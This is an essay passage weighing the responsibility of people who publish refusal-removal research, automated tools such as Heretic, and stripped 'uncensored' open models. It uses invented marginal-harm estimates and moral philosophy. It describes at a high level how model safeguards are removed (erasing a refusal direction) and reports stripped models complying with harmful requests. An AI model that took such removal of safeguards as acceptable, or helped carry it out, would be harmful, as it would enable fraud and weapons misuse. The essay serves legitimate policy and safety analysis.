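In 2025 Civitai, another site for sharing AI models, banned models of real people under pressure from payment processors. It announced the change before deleting the files, and its users organised to save them. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found that users had moved more than five thousand of the models to Hugging Face. Advance notice and another large host with looser enforcement made this much easier.

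Redistributors routinely copy many stripped language models, so 10a Labs argues that removing an original barely reduces the supply. Hugging Face cannot delete copies from other registries such as Ollama. Removing a popular model completely would require finding every copy and persuading several companies to act, and people could still share the files privately.

However, 10a Labs infers this from the number of copies and did not track downloads after a removal. Its argument is strongest for models that redistributors have already packaged. A host that acts within hours of an upload may remove the model before they package it. Takedowns could also reduce casual use without ending availability, since people who depend on one-command installation may not look for a file elsewhere.

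Because three accounts made about half of all the compressed copies, a host could affect far more files by acting against redistributors than by pursuing producers one at a time. The profile and models of the second-largest redistributor, which had posted 936 compressed copies of uncensored models, disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs collected its data. 10a Labs says copies of these files persist elsewhere, but it doesn't report how many survived or why the account vanished. The account's owner may have chosen to leave. Other redistributors could repeat the conversions with automated software if somebody still has the original uncensored models.

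## How much blame does a lower skill barrier add?

In their June 2024 paper, Arditi and colleagues traced refusal to a single direction in a model's activations. Their ethics statement accepted that their method "marginally lowers the bar" for removing refusals. The method needs less than $5 of computing for a 70-billion-weight model, and no collection of harmful answers to train on. But they didn't think it substantially changed the risk of releasing open models, since people could already remove refusals by retraining.

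The paper's wording was more modest, and better, than that of *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, the post that had previewed it two months earlier. The post said that disclosing the method did not appear to add any new risk, citing the low cost of retraining and the public base versions of the same models, which had never had safety training. The point about base models is weak because a base model continues whatever text it receives instead of answering questions, so getting clear instructions out of one takes practice.

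That wording also described the paper fairly when taken alone, since it mostly saved time and money for people who could already retrain a model. But other people soon built on it. After Heretic came out 17 months later, new altered models appeared almost four times as fast as before, by 10a Labs' count. According to The Irish Times, Kawin Ethayarajh, who teaches applied AI at the University of Chicago, told the Financial Times that removing safety features once took "a more informed and persistent actor" and is now much easier for the average person. The average person couldn't use the 2024 paper, so that change came from the tools.

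Arditi sounds unsettled about the result. "I honestly feel a bit torn," he told Stokel-Walker in November 2026, for an article about whether Hugging Face should host abliterated models. *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), a Chinese-language summary of that article, reports that he wants researchers to look for a middle course between models that developers control completely and models with almost no restrictions. That view is about which models should exist now and doesn't imply that he regrets publishing.

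### Counting the people a publication adds

How much harm one publication adds depends on how many people it newly enables and what they go on to do. Its marginal contribution is:

(people newly able to misuse a model × chance that each one does × harm when they do) − the harm that would have happened anyway

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 10,000 people want to misuse a safety-stripped model. Of these, 100 can work from a paper, 2,000 can run a tool and 6,000 can use a finished model, and each larger group includes the smaller ones. The other 4,000 can't do any of the three, though some could use a hosted service.

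If the paper is already public, releasing a tool lets another 1,900 people obtain a safety-stripped model. If the tool is public too, releasing a finished model adds 4,000 more. But if there was a 90% chance that somebody else was about to post an equivalent model, the expected addition falls to 400. Suppose also that 2% of the people added commit a fraud, with an average loss of $5,000. Posting the model then has an expected cost of $40,000, compared with $400,000 if nobody else would have posted one.

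The assumptions about the finished model differ from row to row. The tool is already public in every row except the second. In the rows with a delay, the unit is one person with access for a year, and a better model is assumed to make this one obsolete after a year.

| Assumption | Expected number of people added |
|---|---|
| No substitute would have appeared | 4,000 |
| No substitute would have appeared, and only the paper is public | 5,900 |
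| A substitute was 50% likely, with no delay | 2,000 |
| A substitute was 90% likely, with no delay | 400 |
| A substitute was 99% likely, with no delay | 40 |
| A substitute was certain after 20 days | About 220 |
| A substitute was certain after 90 minutes | Fewer than 1 |
| A substitute was 90% likely after 20 days, and otherwise would never have appeared | About 600 |

The chance of a substitute affects the result most and is the hardest part to estimate. Raising it from 50% to 99% divides the result by 50, and no publisher can estimate it to within a few percentage points. Publishers also have an interest in a high figure. Delay is easier to estimate because people can look at what happened after earlier releases. The 20 days in the table is Volkov's count for the largest Llama 3 model in 2024. A delay of that length leaves a real contribution even when a substitute is certain.

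The result also depends on the order of publication. If the finished model had come out before the tool, it would have added 5,900 people, and the tool would have added nobody for that model. It seems odd for blame to depend so heavily on who got there first. Game theorists deal with this by averaging each contribution over every possible order, which gives a figure called the Shapley value. Here it is about 33 people for the paper, 983 for the tool and 4,983 for the finished model. (The averaging includes some orders that could hardly happen, such as a tool that appears before anyone has a method.)

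These sums treat all misusers as equally dangerous, but somebody who can work from a research paper could probably do more damage than somebody who can only load a file. Suppose each of the 100 skilled people would do as much harm as 100 novices. A paper that newly enabled all of them would add as much harm as 10,000 novices, more than the finished model's 4,000. But most of the 100 could already remove refusals by retraining a model. If the paper newly enabled only ten of them, it would add as much harm as 1,000 novices, a quarter of the finished model's contribution. The paper therefore ranks low mainly because skilled people already had an alternative, which was not true of the bird flu research.

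Nobody has measured the chance of misuse or the average harm for real stripped models, so the example can show only which publications are likely to matter more, not whether any of them matters a great deal.

### "Someone else would have published it"

The reduction from 4,000 people to 400 depends entirely on the claim that somebody else would have posted an equivalent model. Philosophers have examined this kind of excuse closely, mostly in cases about weapons and violence.

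In a 1973 critique of utilitarianism, Bernard Williams described George, a chemist with a family to support who can't find work. A colleague can get him a job in research on chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. If he refuses, the job will go to a chemist without those scruples, who will probably pursue the research with more energy. Someone who looks only at consequences would tell George to take the job. Williams thought this reasoning left out George's integrity, because each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves, rather than for what other people do.

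A publisher has a weaker excuse than George, even if only consequences count. By taking the job, George would keep the more zealous chemist out of it, because only one person can hold it. Posting a stripped model doesn't stop a rival from posting another, and users then have both. A publisher could claim the same benefit only by releasing a safer model that drew users away from worse ones. A model that no longer refused needlessly but still declined to help with mass-casualty weapons might do that.

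In a 1975 paper, Jonathan Glover considered harms that many people cause together. In his example, a hundred bandits raid a village where a hundred people are eating lunch, each from a bowl of a hundred beans. If each bandit steals one bowl, each has harmed someone. If each instead takes one bean from every bowl, no villager can notice the difference any one bandit makes, but the villagers all still go hungry. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm, even if that share is imperceptible.

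CBS News reports that by the autumn of 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 29,000 repositories that advertised models as uncensored or without safeguards. If one of them disappeared, a person looking for such a model would hardly notice. Nearly every publisher can truthfully say this about their own model.

In Glover's case, each theft makes a tiny difference. Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), discussed acts that make no difference on their own. Two people shoot a third at the same moment, and either shot would have been fatal, so each can say that the victim would have died anyway. Parfit replied that such an act can still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm. Suppose 20 accounts post nearly identical stripped versions of a new model in the same week. Together they add 4,000 people, even though no single account adds anyone given the other 19.

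Dividing the total equally would make each account responsible for 200 people. Parfit rejected equal division as a guide to action. If four people are enough to rescue a group of trapped miners, a fifth who counted shares would still join them instead of saving someone else alone. An equal share is therefore a crude way to assign blame afterwards, and the marginal figure is more useful to someone still deciding what to do.

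The excuse that someone else would have published anyway can't clear every publisher at once, because then nobody would be responsible for a supply they all created. It is also partly self-fulfilling, since a substitute is likely largely because many people believe the excuse. The first publisher can't use it as confidently as Parfit's shooters could, because each shooter could point to a shot that someone else actually fired, while the first publisher can point only to what others might have done.

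Still, the excuse contains a lot of truth in some cases. By his own account, Weidmann had stripped Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release, so a hobbyist who posted another general-purpose version the next day probably brought access forward very little, if at all. (This assumes that people had a usable copy of the earlier version. Altering a model and posting it in a convenient form are separate steps.)

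Weidmann needed only 90 minutes because he had his own tool, Heretic, so his speed doesn't show that the tool itself was replaceable. But somebody would probably have built an equally simple tool within a year or two, since several other removal tools existed by the end of 2025 and AI coding assistants were improving fast. If so, Heretic's main contribution was a head start of about a year, much longer than the few hours that separate two versions of Gemma.

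### A tool also works on future models

The example so far covers only a tool's effect on one model. A tool also works on later models, so it may add more harm than any single stripped model.

Suppose ten notable open-weight models come out in a year, and keep the invented groups of 100, 2,000 and 6,000 people. For each model, the chance that somebody posts a good stripped version is 50% without the tool and 95% with it. If nobody posts one, only people who can strip the model themselves can misuse it, which means 100 people without the tool and 2,000 with it.

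On average, 3,050 people could misuse each new model without the tool and 5,800 could with it. The tool adds 2,750 people per model, or 27,500 over the year. If an equivalent tool was 90% likely to appear anyway, only 10% of the yearly total, or 2,750, count toward the blame for publishing it. This is about seven times the 400 for the finished model.

That comparison is exaggerated because it counts the same people up to ten times. When a better stripped model appears in March, someone who got one in January gains only the improvement. If each model after the first counts for a fifth as much as the first, the tool's expected addition falls to 770. Tools also don't work equally well on every new release, as Young's mixed results with Heretic showed. If the tool fails on half of the later models, the figure is about 520, which makes it only slightly worse than the finished model.

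The advantage could disappear for an unusually capable model. Stokel-Walker reports that Anthropic tested GLM-5.3, which can sometimes write working exploits for known browser flaws, and found that it complied with every harmful request in one set of tests once its restrictions were removed. Relatively few people have the equipment to alter a model of that size, so someone else is less likely to release a stripped version and may take longer to do it. The first person to post a convenient stripped version of such a model might therefore add more harm than someone who publishes a tool that people mostly use on small models.

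### Do a method's authors answer for later tools?

In the example, the 2024 paper directly enabled perhaps ten people, but its indirect effect could be much larger. Suppose that retrained models already reached 5,000 of the 6,000 people who could use a finished model, and that tools and models derived from the paper reached the other 1,000. If another team would have published the same finding six months later, the paper gave those 1,000 people access half a year sooner. The table's measure counts this as 500 people, fifty times the direct effect. "Marginally" could therefore describe the paper's direct effect accurately but still mislead readers about its indirect effect.

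The invented six-month delay is plausible because other researchers were close. In their April 2024 post, Arditi and colleagues described earlier work that had separated harmful from harmless requests along similar directions in a model's activity. One group had extracted a refusal direction, but found that pushing the model away from it did not get around refusals in open-ended answers. Arditi and colleagues succeeded by erasing the direction instead. It would be surprising if years had passed before anyone else tried that.

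The team could also have foreseen that somebody would probably turn the method into an easy tool, though they could hardly have predicted Heretic in detail. In their post, they described the method as simpler and cheaper than retraining, both of which made it worth packaging, and they linked to a demonstration that others could run. Hobbyists had already been sharing retrained models for a year.

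Researchers who publish a method are less responsible for a tool based on it than the person who builds the tool, even if they could foresee it. If scientists were fully responsible for every foreseeable application of their work, they could publish very little. Weidmann made his own decision to build Heretic 17 months after the paper, when abliterated models were already common, and he did the work that let people use the method without understanding it. Heretic has also moved partly beyond the paper's method.

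However, it would be inconsistent to count the defences that other people built on the paper in favour of publishing without counting the tools against it. Both were indirect effects that the team could foresee, and the team hoped to encourage sturdier safeguards and inform decisions about whether to release more powerful models. Even with the tools counted, the finding still seems worth publishing, because the people who gained most from them could already download retrained models and the defenders had no comparable target to protect.

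The demonstration and the code are more open to question, since neither was necessary for the warning. If they made the first tutorials appear a few weeks earlier, the team is more clearly responsible for those weeks than for everything built on the idea. That probably adds only a little blame, and the open code made the result easier to check.

A researcher who published a similar method today would know much more about what hobbyists do with such work, and so would have reason to take greater care. But another way to remove refusals from an ordinary model would enable very few additional people, because easy tools are already public. A method that defeated the new tamper-resistant defences would enable more, especially if it came with code that someone could add to an existing tool within days.

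### Four ways to assign the blame

Blame could depend only on marginal harm. On this view, Weidmann deserves far more blame than the latest person to upload an ordinary stripped model. This focuses on what happens to victims, but it makes blame depend on facts a publisher can't know, such as whether a stranger was about to upload the same thing. Two people could post the same model an hour apart, for the same reasons, and deserve very different amounts of blame.

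Judging people by what they intended and knew avoids that problem. *Heretic and the new reality of modifiable AI safety* (2026) quotes Heretic's own description, "fully automatic censorship removal". Weidmann told Stokel-Walker that abliteration "turns a model into an answering machine" and does nothing more. Neither statement expresses a wish for anyone to commit a crime. An extremist who posts a stripped model to help with attacks has a much worse aim, even if nobody downloads it.

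A well-meaning toolmaker with many thousands of users can add more harm than an extremist with none, so comparing their characters, though reasonable, leaves out scale. Knowing about those users should also make the toolmaker more careful, because even a small rate of misuse among them means many misusers.

Some people would especially blame whoever publishes the finished model. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that it was "not altogether helpful" for such models to be available to everyone through Hugging Face. Stokel-Walker acknowledges that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but distinguishes that from unrestricted mass distribution. The invented numbers support this distinction, since the finished model adds about twice as many people as the tool.

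But the last step isn't the same for everyone. Someone comfortable with commands needs only Heretic, while others need a compressed copy or a website. If blame went mainly to whoever took the last step, much of it would fall on redistributors who use automated conversion software, and little on the toolmaker. The better reason to blame someone who produces the finished model is that they can see what they have made and could still keep it private, restore some of its refusals or share it only with people they have checked.

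The original developer could also have prevented all of this by not publishing the weights. Google told the Financial Times that abliteration is "a known technical challenge facing all open models". A company that knows this can't rely on refusals to make a dangerous model safe to release, so it should assess the model as if its refusals had already been removed. A person close to Meta said the company assesses its open models' capabilities before release and withholds any that pose a "catastrophic" risk unless it finds sufficient ways to reduce the danger.

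An article in CTC Sentinel (2026), the journal of West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, calls for developers to test how well a model resists abliteration before they publish it, and for duties on companies that run models for other people. The article objects that developers currently test safety in private, against their own standards, and don't have to publish the results.

Developers carry the most blame when the danger comes from the model's knowledge or abilities. Abliteration doesn't teach a model how to make a pathogen, so if a stripped model can give real help with one, its developer released that ability. OpenAI tried to address this in its gpt-oss models by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. Ethayarajh doubts that this is enough, because a model trained without such material may not detect harmful use.

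Fraud is different, because any model that can write a good business letter can write a convincing scam. A developer couldn't take that ability out without ruining the model. Refusals were one of the few protections available, and someone else deliberately removed them. Blame is not a fixed amount, so a developer's carelessness doesn't excuse the person who removed the refusals.

The most reasonable approach combines these views by starting with the harm a publisher could have expected to add, given what they knew at the time, and then adjusting for purpose, knowledge and benefits. This removes most of the luck from the marginal view, because a publisher who didn't know that a rival was about to upload isn't blamed less because of it. It also prevents good intentions from excusing a large and obvious risk.

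On this basis, publishing a paper like the one from 2024 deserves the least blame. Posting one more stripped version of a small, popular model deserves somewhat more, because the finished file is usually less useful to defenders and its publisher knows it will answer dangerous requests. The expected harm is still small, because many substitutes are easy to download. Releasing an easy, general removal tool deserves more blame than either, because people use it to make the stripped models they post and it works on many later releases.

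Publishing a finished model deserves more blame than publishing a tool in two situations. The first is when the model is much more capable than any already stripped model and has no close substitute. The second is when the publisher has good reason to think that a particular recipient plans a crime. In that case the number of other copies online hardly matters, because the publisher has chosen to help someone they had reason to refuse.
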